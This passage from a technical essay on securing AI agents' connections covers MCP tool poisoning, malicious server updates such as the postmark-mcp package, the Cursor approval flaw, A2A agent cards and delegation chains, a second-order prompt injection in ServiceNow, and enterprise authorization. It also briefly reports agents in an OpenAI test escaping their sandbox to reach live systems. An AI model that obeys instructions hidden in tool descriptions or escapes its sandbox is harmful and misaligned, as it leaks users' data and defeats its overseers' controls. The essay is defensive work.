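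The lifetime is only a hint, so the server can change its tools before the lifetime expires. McCaffrey acknowledges that a malicious server could set an excessively long lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore that value. While a client uses an old list, the model doesn't see new text in the list, but the program behind it can still change.

Clients respond differently to notices that a tool list has changed. The Python software kit for Model Context Protocol (MCP) discards its cached list when a notice arrives, even if the list is still fresh. Cursor's command-line tool ignores the notice until the user restarts the session, according to the forum request *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*. Neither behaviour shows the change to a person. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reported in March that current clients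 did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

### Hidden instructions in a description

Whoever writes a tool's description can use it to give the model instructions, an attack known as tool poisoning. The currency converter's description might tell the model to include the employee's bank details in every request. The instruction can also be about other servers' tools, and it can work even if the model never calls the converter.

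A rule that requires new approval only when a tool's description changes will miss any poisoned text that was there from the start. Someone has to read the full description before approving the server, but VS Code's trust dialog, for example, appears too early for that.

Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of hidden instructions and found none, which gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the share of servers that contain them. That bound is too low because the search recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. Counting only those repositories, the same calculation gives about 0.09%. The search would also have missed disguised instructions, and a remote server can send descriptions that differ from its published code. Still, crude poisoning seems to be rare among public servers.

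### Cursor and postmark-mcp

Two cases from 2025 involved changes after approval, one to a host's configuration and the other to a server's code.

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor. When a project's files listed an MCP server, Cursor asked the user to approve it once and stored the approval under the entry's name. Someone with write access to a shared project could add an entry with a harmless launch command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project. In a demonstration, the researchers used the flaw to gain lasting remote access to the machine running Cursor.

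They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official vulnerability record, rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

The fix covers the configuration but not the server's code, and the code is what changed in `postmark-mcp`. This package, published on npm, the main public store of JavaScript software, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Fifteen earlier versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's author. According to Koi, the security company that discovered it, nothing else changed. The tool still sent the emails agents requested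 and reported success.

Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. The package's author had copied Postmark's public code and used the same name, so people who installed the package had trusted an impostor from the start.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which suggests that the case was not the betrayal of long-standing trust that Koi describes. OSV published a warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. A company that waited two weeks before installing any new release would have seen the warning in time, although the same delay would hold back urgent security fixes.

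The damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, based on about 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already installed.

### Two tools with the same name

A call can go to the wrong server even if the approved tool hasn't changed. In MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers. If the currency converter adds its own tool called `submit_claim`, the host has two tools with that name, and the employee's receipts may go to the converter's operator.

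*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists name conflicts separately from poisoned descriptions and malicious updates, and they also need a different remedy. Hosts that combine several servers should distinguish their tools, for example with a prefix, as in `finance.submit_claim`. The prefix should come from the host's own settings, because two servers can report the same server name. Saved approvals need to include the prefix too, because "always allow `submit_claim`" would otherwise cover every tool with that name.

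A prefix prevents the host from confusing the two tools, but the model still chooses between them, largely by their descriptions. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods that choose tools by description against impostors with copied descriptions. The methods did little better than chance, which is 1 in *k* + 1 when there are *k* impostors. An agent that needs only one claims tool is safer if the host hides the other.

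### Fixed versions

For a local server, the simplest protection against unwanted updates is to name an exact version in the launch command instead of `@latest`. Anyone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would still have been running an impostor's software, but without the line of code that stole email. However, someone must then review and install each update, and a server that isn't updated keeps its known vulnerabilities.

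A tool can also behave differently even when its exact version is fixed. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks, and seven tools began to respond differently although their recorded versions had not changed. Three reported the weather and had legitimate new content. Three others changed the form of their error messages after a reinstall, because the software kit they used accepted a range of versions of another library. The seventh, which recommends Amazon cloud documentation, changed until its responses had no measurable similarity to the originals. The researchers saw no sign of malice in any of the seven.

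A developer can keep a server's libraries from changing by fixing the version of every component the server depends on. Users can't fix the version of a remote server, because its operator decides what runs. Kraishan recommends that clients at least record the web host of each remote server and a fingerprint of each local package on first use, and alert the user if either changes. This would flag all 370 moves in the registry data, most of which were harmless.

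### Stored hashes and when to ask again

A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. A host can store a hash of each tool's definition at approval, recompute it whenever the client fetches the tool list, and ask for approval again if the two differ. It should also keep the full definition, because the hashes alone can't show what changed.

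The developer has to choose which fields to include in a tool's fingerprint. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, deliberately provides no standard hash because some systems need to track only inputs and others also need to track descriptions. A July 2026 release of a software kit from Vercel, a web hosting company, fingerprints the description, input schema and title, but not the annotations. If a server newly marked `delete_claim` as read-only, a check of those three fields would miss the change, and a host that trusts the annotation might stop asking for approval before deletions.

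MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal, still open in May, that would require servers to publish a hash of every tool. The proposal was not among the changes in the July revision of the Model Context Protocol. Published hashes would make tool definitions easier to compare. But a dishonest server could publish a new hash with each new definition, so the protection comes from the host's own record of what someone approved.

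Asking about every difference produces many prompts, so a host might ask only when inputs, permissions or annotations change. Suppose the finance server goes through eight changes in six months, and the host also asks about new tools under either rule:

| Change | Ask about every change | Ask about inputs, permissions and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrected in a description | Asks | Does not ask |
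| Description of `list_claims` made clearer | Asks | Does not ask |
| `payee_account` added to `submit_claim` | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_claim` newly marked read-only | Asks | Asks |
| `submit_claim` requires a broader scope | Asks | Asks |
| New tool `export_claims` | Asks | Asks |
| Hidden instruction added to the description of `list_claims` | Asks | Does not ask |
| Server starts copying claims to an outsider | Does not ask | Does not ask |

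The narrower rule cuts the prompts from seven to four, but one of the three prompts it removes was for an attack. The rule misses it because it ignores the field that an attacker would use to instruct the model. MCP's tool definitions do not list scopes, so the prompt about the broader scope comes through step-up authorization instead.

Asking people to approve every change may be practical. Kraishan's data contain 16,627 changes across the 8,900 servers over at most eleven months, or about 1.9 per server. An agent with ten such servers would produce roughly twenty prompts in that time. Changes to tool definitions would add to this, but even five times as many prompts would mean only two or three a week, which people might still read.

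The narrower rule would avoid the most approval prompts with servers published on npm, where Liu and colleagues found that description edits and added tools were the most frequent changes. A host can avoid many of the same prompts more safely if it keeps giving the model the old description until someone has time to review the new one, so that unreviewed text never reaches the model.

Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* describes a tool that works similarly, generating fixed definitions for a developer to keep with the application. But an old description can become wrong. If the finance server starts to expect amounts in pence, an agent with the old description will claim 42.5 pence instead of £42.50 for the train ticket.

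A company with hundreds of servers may have to decide which to review first. Kraishan found that servers whose advertised details had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious weakness, which seems a good reason to start with them. But Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and found that choosing servers by their past changes leaves too many later changes unchecked. Bharti recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and checking all servers periodically.

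### Changed behaviour behind the same description

Both rules fail in the last row of the table because the host hashes only the tool's definition, not the program that handles the call. If the finance server's operator changes that program but not the definition, the hash stays the same. The host can also hash the program's files, but only if the server is local.

What the host can observe is how the tool responds. In the method that Chen and colleagues propose, the host sends a tool a large set of test inputs at approval and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that vary anyway. Later it sends a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the responses with the stored ones. If a changed tool still responds correctly to a share *ρ* of inputs, the chance that *m* independent tests reveal the change is

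*P(detection) = 1 − ρᵐ*

if the host treats any mismatch as a change. For a tool that misbehaves on one input in twenty, *ρ* is 0.95, so 32 tests have an 81% chance of catching it and 90 tests have a 99% chance. The selection has to stay secret, because a tool that recognises the tests can answer them correctly and misbehave on everything else.

The researchers tested the check with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with altered copies. The check reduced the number of tasks that received at least one wrong value from 15 to nine. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose tests never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark recorded complete success in every case, so its scores would not have revealed the wrong values.

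A full check took up to 512 calls per tool, which can take minutes on a slow remote server. The tests must also be limited to read-only tools or run in a sandbox, because testing a tool like `submit_claim` could otherwise file hundreds of claims. The method also cannot detect an action that leaves the response unchanged, so it would miss a version of `postmark-mcp` that copies every email but returns the usual reply.

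### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that a tool's provider sign the tool's definition with a private key. The signed definition includes a version number and a list of the permissions the tool requires, which ordinary MCP definitions lack. The client checks the signature and asks the user to approve the tool again when the version changes. An outsider who alters the definition on its way to the client cannot produce a valid signature.

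A dishonest provider, however, can sign a poisoned description as easily as an honest one. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a change to the program behind a tool would require a new version and so a new approval, but this works only if the provider issues a new version. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have changed the program and left the signed definition as it was. A signature would have helped only users who knew Postmark's real key and refused anything signed with a different one.

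Signing also needs a way to distribute keys, replace them and recover when someone steals one. An individual draft by Sharif, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, covers both key management and signed tool definitions, but it is not a standard. Like the signed admission documents described earlier, signatures are of little use until ordinary servers publish them.

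### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage when nobody notices a change. If Cursor had run its MCP servers in containers without access to the developer's files or credentials, the swapped command would have given an attacker much less. However, containers take work to set up, and some servers need the access that a container removes.

A rule that allowed `postmark-mcp` to connect only to Postmark would have let the stolen emails through, because the package sent them as ordinary blind copies through the same Postmark service it used for legitimate email. Stopping them would have required a limit on recipients, enforced somewhere the package's author could not change it.

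A host can also isolate servers by loading the currency converter only in sessions that have no access to the finance server or other private data. An agent misled by a poisoned converter description then can't leak claims or misuse the payment tool. But the agent can no longer convert the price of the Swiss ticket and submit the claim in one session, so the employee has to copy the converted price into the claim session herself.

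## Connecting an agent to other agents

An agent can also hand a whole job to another agent, which then chooses its own tools. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to book a return train to Zurich for under £200, and the assistant passes the request to a travel agency's agent. In A2A, her assistant is the client and the agency's agent is the remote agent. Her company may have approved the remote agent without knowing which tools it uses or whether it passes work on to other agents.

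### The Agent Card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a remote agent's Agent Card to give a name, a description, a version, an address, the data formats the agent handles and a list of its skills. This invented card is for the travel agent:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Travel Agent",
  "description": "Plans and books business trips",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
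    "url": "https://travel.example/a2a/v1",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "extendedAgentCard": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "agencyLogin": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
        "openIdConnectUrl": "https://login.travel.example/.well-known/openid-configuration"
      }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
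  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-trip",
    "name": "Book a trip",
    "description": "Finds and books trains, flights and hotels",
    "tags": ["travel", "booking"]
  }]
}
```

Unlike an MCP tool, a skill has no input schema, and the client doesn't call it by name. The assistant sends a request, often in ordinary language, and the travel agent works out what to do.

The line `"extendedAgentCard": true` means a client can fetch a fuller card after it signs in. That card may list more skills, and different clients may get different versions. Someone who reviews only the public card could therefore approve the travel agent without seeing everything it offers the assistant. The reviewer should fetch the fuller card with the credentials the assistant will use.

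### Tasks, messages and artifacts

The assistant starts by sending a message. For a simple question, such as whether the agency sells rail tickets, the travel agent can reply with another message. For longer work it opens a task, which has its own ID and moves through a series of states:

| Stage | States | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Submitted, working | The travel agent is comparing trains |
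| Paused | Input required, authorization required | It needs a departure time, or permission to buy |
| Finished | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | It has bought the ticket, or stopped without one |

A ninth value is for tasks whose state is unknown. The two agents use messages to discuss the work, and the travel agent should send its results as artifacts, such as a PDF of the ticket.

The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so the history can't be relied on as a complete record of the conversation. A company that wants to know what its assistant asked for and agreed to should store the messages itself. The assistant can ask the travel agent to cancel a task, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed, and the travel agent may already have bought the ticket.

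### Three ways to find an agent

If the assistant knows the travel agency's web domain, it can look for the card at a standard address, `https://travel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also search a registry of agents, or a developer can put the card or its address in the assistant's settings.

With direct configuration, a person has chosen the agent. With a registry, the choice depends partly on whoever decides which agents to list. Finding an agent at the standard address requires only a domain name, which the model might have taken from a web page or an email.

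A2A does not define a standard programming interface for registries, as Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A* points out. A client that can search one registry may need new code to search another. Each registry also sets its own rules for accepting agents, so a company can't assume that two registries have checked the same things.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes discovery before a task from discovery during one, when the agent searches because an unforeseen need has arisen. In the second case, the employee may have approved the trip before anyone, including her assistant, knew that the travel agent would be involved. A host can address this by keeping its own list of permitted remote agents and checking every card against it, however the assistant found the card.

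### What a signed card proves

A client reads an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that an attacker who substitutes a false card could send the client's requests to a different host, remove a sign-in requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks.

To prevent this, the provider can sign the card. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since.

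The client still has to know whose key it is. The signature can include a web address for the public key. If the client trusts any key it finds there, an impostor can sign a false card and supply the key that validates it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends a trust policy that specifies which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and how to handle revoked keys.

Signing agent cards is optional in A2A. Clients "SHOULD" verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but they don't have to. In AG2, developers turn on signing and verification separately, so a provider may sign a card that clients never check.

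A card with a valid signature from the real travel agency can still exaggerate what the agent does well. The signature also does not assure the employee's company that the agent will handle her data honestly, and it does not give her assistant permission to use the agent. As with a signed tool definition, the agency can replace what the agent relies on, including its model, tools and suppliers, without changing the card.

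### Credentials and paused tasks

The card specifies what kind of credential the client needs, such as an API key or an OAuth token. The client has to obtain the credential outside A2A. For example, an administrator at the employee's company might register the assistant with the travel agency and store a key for it. For connections between companies, someone may have to repeat this setup for every agent and every partner.

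The travel agent must check the credential on every request, but its operator decides what each client may do. Those rules can be broad. For example, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the same two accepted OAuth scopes for fetching a task and for deleting a notification setting, so the scope alone doesn't distinguish reading data from changing it.

Sometimes the remote agent needs more authority partway through a task. Suppose the only train under £200 has a non-refundable fare, and the travel agent wants approval before it buys the ticket. The request works like this:

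1. The travel agent changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs.
2. The assistant can ask the employee, consult another agent or service, provide the authorization itself, or refuse.
3. If the assistant is working for yet another agent, it can pause its own task too, which passes the request up the chain.
4. The travel agent receives the approval or credential, normally through a separate secure channel, and can resume at once.

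The request may reach a person, but step 2 also lets software answer it. The travel agent doesn't have to tell the assistant when it resumes, so an assistant that isn't watching the task may not notice the purchase.

Some systems send the credential inside an A2A message instead. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, documents a policy where the client replies to a paused task by sending an access token in the message. If the message passes through several agents, each can read the token. A2A recommends encrypting such credentials and tying them to the agent that requested them, so the others can't use them.

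A2A does not define what the resulting approval covers. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery software for agents, quotes the relevant passage of the working draft. The draft leaves the approval's scope, duration and revocation to the remote agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol. Unless one of those three provides for it, agents must not assume that a credential also covers later messages in the same task. An employee who approves a £180 ticket therefore has to find out from the travel agency whether she has also approved a later rebooking.

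### Tools that the caller cannot see

An MCP server lists its tools, so a host can show them to the user, block some of them and check whether they have changed. A client can't do any of this with a remote agent, because it never sees the agent's tools.

The assistant can still use those hidden tools indirectly by sending requests to the travel agent. Suppose the company has blocked the assistant's email tool so that it can't send confidential files to outsiders. If the travel agent can email itineraries, the assistant can ask it to email other text to any address, because the block covers only what the assistant does directly. The travel agent might also be able to add MCP servers on its own, which would give the assistant indirect access to tools that didn't exist when the company approved the connection.

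Gateways are also less useful here. They can block an MCP tool by name, but A2A messages have no field for the skill or operation the client wants. A gateway can block the travel agent altogether, but it would have to interpret the text of each message to allow price enquiries and stop purchases.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The remote agent could then refuse anything outside the declaration. Because a client could declare anything, the declaration must only narrow what the client may already do. Nobody has registered such an extension yet, and it would depend on the remote agent to compare the declaration with its actual work.

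A2A's designers deliberately made remote agents opaque so that the travel agency can keep its systems private and change them without breaking its customers' software. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a manager's agent asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient, and the supplier may suggest a substitute. The manager doesn't need to inspect the supplier's stock system.

But a manager who deals with a supplier usually has a contract and a spending limit. This suggests judging a remote agent by what the client sends it and what it can commit the client to. The company could give the travel agent only the employee's name and travel dates, and pay with a card that declines any charge above £200. The company can set both limits without a list of the agent's tools.

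A remote agent, like a server that fetches web pages, brings two parts of the lethal trifecta, because its replies may contain an attacker's instructions and the assistant can send private data to it.

### A chain of three agents

Now suppose that the travel agent passes the booking to a rail company's agent, which issues tickets through an MCP server. Auth0 separates the questions of who is calling, on whose behalf, how that person consented and what the caller may do. In a typical set-up where each agent uses its own credential, the answers change at every step:

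| Step | Credential | What limits the action | What the receiver knows about the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | Her company sign-in | Her permissions and the assistant's settings | Who she is |
| Assistant to travel agent | The company's credential at the agency | What the agency allows the company | What the assistant's message contains |
| Travel agent to rail agent | The agency's credential at the rail company | What the rail company allows the agency | A passenger name, which it cannot verify |
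| Rail agent to ticket server | The rail agent's access token | The token's scopes and the server's own checks | Perhaps the name on the ticket |

The employee's permissions apply only in the first row. The agents communicate her £200 limit as text in a message, so each agent has to understand it and pass it on. The agency's account with the rail company may allow purchases of thousands of pounds. If the travel agent leaves out the limit, the rail agent can issue a £400 ticket, and every credential check will succeed.

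Her consent also gets weaker with each connection. She asked for a train and her company approved the travel agent, but the agency chose the rail agent and the rail company chose the ticket server. Neither she nor her company approved the last two connections, and they may never learn of them.

Sending her own access token down the chain would identify her, but it would also let the other agents act as her wherever the token works. A safer token would name her as the user and the rail agent as the party acting for her, and would permit only this purchase.

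### ServiceNow's discoverable agents

Delegation can create security risks even when all the agents belong to one company. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, described a weakness in Now Assist, the AI platform of the software company ServiceNow. By default, the platform grouped agents into teams and let them discover one another. An attacker could plant instructions that a harmless agent would later read, and that agent could then recruit a more powerful one.

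AppOmni found that an attacker could use this to copy sensitive data, change records and gain further privileges, even with ServiceNow's protection features turned on. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* compares the misled agent to an insider who gets a more senior colleague to help.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research, agreed that it was "expected behavior" but considered this more alarming than a bug (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents that same month (AppOmni, 2025), but ServiceNow did not dispute how the agents behaved.

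As with tools, reviewing each agent separately could miss problems that arise from combining them. A team of ten agents that can all recruit one another has 90 possible delegations from one agent to another. Adding an eleventh agent creates 20 more, and the administrator approves them all by leaving a default setting on.

AppOmni recommends requiring a person to supervise powerful agents, turning off the setting that lets agents override this supervision, and separating agents with different duties into different teams. Separation is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if the supervisor approves a request without reading it.

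### Authority that travels with the task

Several proposals would let a server at the end of a chain check what the user approved at the beginning. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. This agent delegates to a specialist agent, which reads the logs and decides to restart the payment service. A rule requires approval for restarts, so both agents pause their tasks and the engineer sees the request.

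The engineer can judge whether the restart serves the original goal, which a reviewer who saw only the command could not do. After approval, an issuer would create a token naming the engineer, both agents, the task and the one service to restart. The server would check the token before acting, and the token would expire when the task ends.

Parts of this already exist. AGNTCY's software can verify who published an agent, check a policy on each tool call and send an approval request to someone's phone. The declaration of intended work, the link between approval rules and A2A's paused state, and the token do not exist yet.

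The token could limit the agent to restarting one service, but it could not enforce "if that is safe", because a server can't check a restart against a goal written in ordinary language. Under RFC 8693, the OAuth standard that defines the token's list of agents, servers must base access decisions on the user and the current agent and treat earlier agents as information only, so the list is more useful for investigating the chain than for restricting it.

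AGNTCY cites a cybersecurity test at OpenAI to argue for task-bound authority. In the test, agents with a legitimate assignment exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox and reached live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A narrower token limits what an agent can do with access that someone deliberately gave it, but it would not have closed that flaw.

Other proposals deal with different parts of the problem. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) would let an agent in a paused task present digitally signed credentials from independent organisations, such as proof of a certification. Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026) proposes a new authorization protocol for agents, with arrangements for two, three or four parties. An agency gains little from adopting either proposal until its partners adopt it too.

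### Anumati and the terms an agent accepts

Access is only one of the things that agents agree on. The travel agency may allow the assistant to request fares but forbid it to store them, for example. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a way for agents to accept such terms and record how they follow them. The proposal uses three kinds of document:

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
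|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The remote agent's operator | Numbered versions of the terms, divided into clauses |
| Consent record | The calling agent | Whether it understands and accepts each clause |
| Adherence event | The calling agent, before each action | The clause it considered, its decision and its reasons |

The calling agent has to respond to every clause. If it disputes a clause, the remote agent blocks only the skills that the clause governs. A new version of the terms requires a new consent record, and so does a change to the calling agent's model, tools or settings.

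Kadaboina wants these records to prove that the terms were read as well as accepted. He once built a system that recorded exactly which terms each customer of a consumer technology company had accepted, and the median customer spent less than four seconds on the page. A model can read every clause before every action, and the adherence events are meant to show that it did.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read three prohibitions from a data analysis agent, and the model accepted all three. When the marketing agent then tried to analyse data for behavioural profiling, the software blocked the call and cited the relevant clause. It allowed a second call, for statistical analysis.

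The calling agent stated both purposes itself. If it had labelled the profiling as statistical analysis, the check might have allowed it. Kadaboina acknowledges that the system assumes good faith, that agents vouch for their own understanding and that a dishonest agent could create false evidence. He expects companies to use it first between agents inside one organisation. He used a formal model to check the rules for giving and renewing consent, and all nine properties he tested held. The formal check covered a limited number of steps and could not show whether an agent's stated reasons were true.

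### Whether an agent's acceptance is its user's consent

Anumati's consent record names the person the agent acts for, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to ask that person. Kadaboina cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. Under that section, software can form a contract that binds its user even if the user doesn't know about it. The act dates from 1999, when such software mostly followed fixed instructions, so courts may yet decide differently when the software is an AI model that interprets terms.

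The contract can be valid without the user having consented to its terms. Suppose the employee tells her assistant to accept an agency's terms only if the agency deletes her details after the trip. If the assistant finds such a clause and accepts the terms, it has carried out her decision. She set the condition that mattered to her, even though she hasn't read the terms.

If a user asks only for a train, and her assistant accepts a clause that lets a travel agency sell her travel history, she might be legally bound by it. But she made no decision about her travel history. A detailed record of the model's reasoning would not change that, and would only help her find out later what the assistant had agreed to.

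Anumati could support real consent if the assistant compared each clause with limits the employee had set beforehand. The assistant could dispute any clause outside those limits, and the remote agent would then block the affected skills until the employee decided. This would need a reliable method of comparison. Kadaboina warns that a language model may read the same policy differently on two occasions, and recommends a more predictable method for real use.

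A chain of agents makes this harder, because Anumati keeps a separate series of records for each pair. The assistant accepts the travel agency's terms, and the travel agency's agent accepts the rail company's. The rail company holds the authoritative copy of the record of that second acceptance, so the employee may be unable to see the terms under which the company received her name. If the travel agency later changes its agent's model, the new model must read and accept the rail company's terms, again without asking her.

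## Approving connections for a whole organisation

A company with 500 employees probably doesn't want each of them to assess the finance server separately. An administrator can decide for everyone, so the employee with the train ticket finds the server already connected and never sees its consent page. The administrator can apply that decision through the company's sign-in system, the host's settings, a private registry or a gateway, though none of these covers every connection.

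### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Many companies use an identity provider, a service such as Okta through which staff sign in to their work applications. The provider is not normally involved when one application connects to another. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, lets the provider decide whether to allow the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains the procedure, which relies on a signed statement defined in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard.

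Suppose an outside supplier hosts the finance server and its authorization server. EMA then works like this:

1. The employee signs in to her assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the finance server, listing the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy, which may depend on her group or role. It either refuses or signs an assertion, possibly with fewer scopes.
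4. The assistant presents the assertion to the finance server's authorization server.
5. The authorization server checks the assertion, applies its own rules and returns an access token. It can also refuse or remove scopes.
6. The assistant calls the finance server with the access token.

This invented example shows the main contents of an assertion:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
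  "sub": "employee-2041",
  "aud": "https://auth.finance.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://finance.example/mcp",
  "scope": "claims:read claims:write",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900,
  "jti": "7f3c91"
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* summarises the assertion as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The assertion expires after 300 seconds. It lists scopes but not tools, so the administrator's decision also covers any tool the supplier later adds under `claims:write`. It also doesn't show which of the assistant's agents is acting. The draft has an optional field for that, but leaves the rules for checking it to later extensions.

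The authorization server has to check the assertion carefully, because no consent page follows. Anthropic gives server developers nine checks. For example, the issuer's address must exactly match the one the customer registered, and the server should accept each assertion only once.

Anthropic also offers a beta version in which Claude issues the assertion itself. A company can use it without an identity provider, but Anthropic then both vouches for the user and supplies the application requesting access. Customers' issuer addresses differ only at the end, so a server that compared just the first part could let in another company's staff. The assertion confirms that the user belongs to the company's Claude organisation and includes their email address, but not their groups.

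### Which consent pages disappear

EMA removes the consent page that each server's authorization server would otherwise show. The employee still signs in to her assistant, and the identity provider can require a more recent sign-in before it issues an assertion.

| Decision | With individual consent | With EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to connect the server | The employee adds it | An administrator enables it for her role |
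| Which scopes to grant | The employee agrees on a consent page | An administrator sets a limit, which the authorization server can reduce |
| Which records she can reach | The service's own permissions decide | No change |
| Whether a call goes ahead | The host's approval settings decide | No change |

With EMA, Notion still checks what each person can access on every request. EMA therefore doesn't have to give employees new permissions, but it can let an agent use the permissions they already have. Supabase, which hosts databases, previously let only an organisation's owners authorise Claude to connect. Now an administrator enables the connection once, and it is available to every employee who signs in to Claude. A developer may therefore have an agent with access to her databases without having asked for one.

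Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes how an administrator tests the link to the identity provider, selects which roles get the MCP server and chooses which scopes Claude may request. A company can try a server with one team before giving it to everyone by selecting only that team's role.

Two settings can undermine the administrator's decision. Claude lets a company leave individual sign-in on alongside managed authorization, and prompts users to sign in individually if managed authorization fails. This keeps people working when the identity provider is down, but a company that wants the identity provider's refusal to be final should turn individual sign-in off. Employees can also add personal connectors, so EMA alone doesn't give the company a complete list of what its agents can reach.

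### How quickly access ends

When an organisation revokes access at the identity provider, the provider stops issuing assertions, but access tokens that authorization servers have already issued keep working until they expire or someone cancels them. The Model Context Protocol guide says that revocation takes effect immediately, which is true only for new assertions. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, an assertion lasts five minutes and an access token lasts 24 hours. An employee dismissed just after her assistant received such a token could therefore keep access for almost a day.

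Anthropic suggests that a token might last one hour, since Claude can get a new one without involving the user. This shortens the time a dismissed employee keeps access to about an hour. Services may offer faster ways to cut someone off. For instance, an administrator can end one person's managed access to the search service Exa from Okta or Exa. Anyone who needs access to stop within minutes can ask each supplier how to cancel tokens it has already issued.

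### Where EMA does not apply

EMA needs support from the identity provider, the host and the server's authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol, it launched with Okta as the only identity provider, Claude and VS Code as hosts, and seven services, including Asana, Figma and Supabase. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that companies can also add EMA to servers they build themselves.

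A server that requires no token, such as the currency converter, never triggers the exchange, so the identity provider cannot refuse the connection. Most local servers are also outside EMA, because they take credentials from the user's computer. Parecki and colleagues recommend it only for applications that can prove their identity with a secret or key, and direct other applications to the ordinary consent page.

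An assertion is valid for only one authorization server. If the travel agent passes a booking to the rail agent, the rail company can't accept the assertion that the employee's assistant gave the travel agency. Each further connection needs its own assertion or another form of authorization.

### Allowlists, private registries and gateways

A company can cover some of these gaps with other controls:

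| Control | What it can see | What it can refuse | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | The user, the application, the server and the scopes | An assertion, and so a managed token | Servers without sign-in, local servers, personal connectors |
| Allowlist in managed host settings | Every server the host is about to load, including local ones | Loading the server | Hosts the company doesn't manage |
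| Private registry | The entries that employees and agents search | A listing | Servers that someone adds by address |
| Gateway | Requests to remote servers that pass through it | A server, a method or a single tool | Local servers and traffic that takes another route |

An allowlist works only if the company distributes it through settings that employees can't override in the host. Of the controls in the table, only an allowlist can stop a local server before it starts. If the list identifies servers only by name, someone can give an unapproved server an approved name. It is better to identify a remote server by its web address and a local one by its exact launch command, with a fixed version. An allowlist won't stop a developer from installing a different code editor, or an agent with command-line access from running a server's program directly.

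A private registry helps people find servers that the company has reviewed, but it can't stop them from using others on its own. The host must also refuse servers that aren't in the registry. Removing an entry may not affect copies that people have already installed, so the company needs a separate way to disable those.

A gateway can also check each call and take over part of the sign-in. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, by Posta, Pathan and Kobler, describes gateway software that supports EMA. But employees can bypass a gateway unless the company's network blocks direct connections to other servers. A local server's exchanges with the host stay on the laptop, so they never pass through the gateway. If that server then contacts the internet, its traffic appears on the network as ordinary web traffic with no tool names in it.

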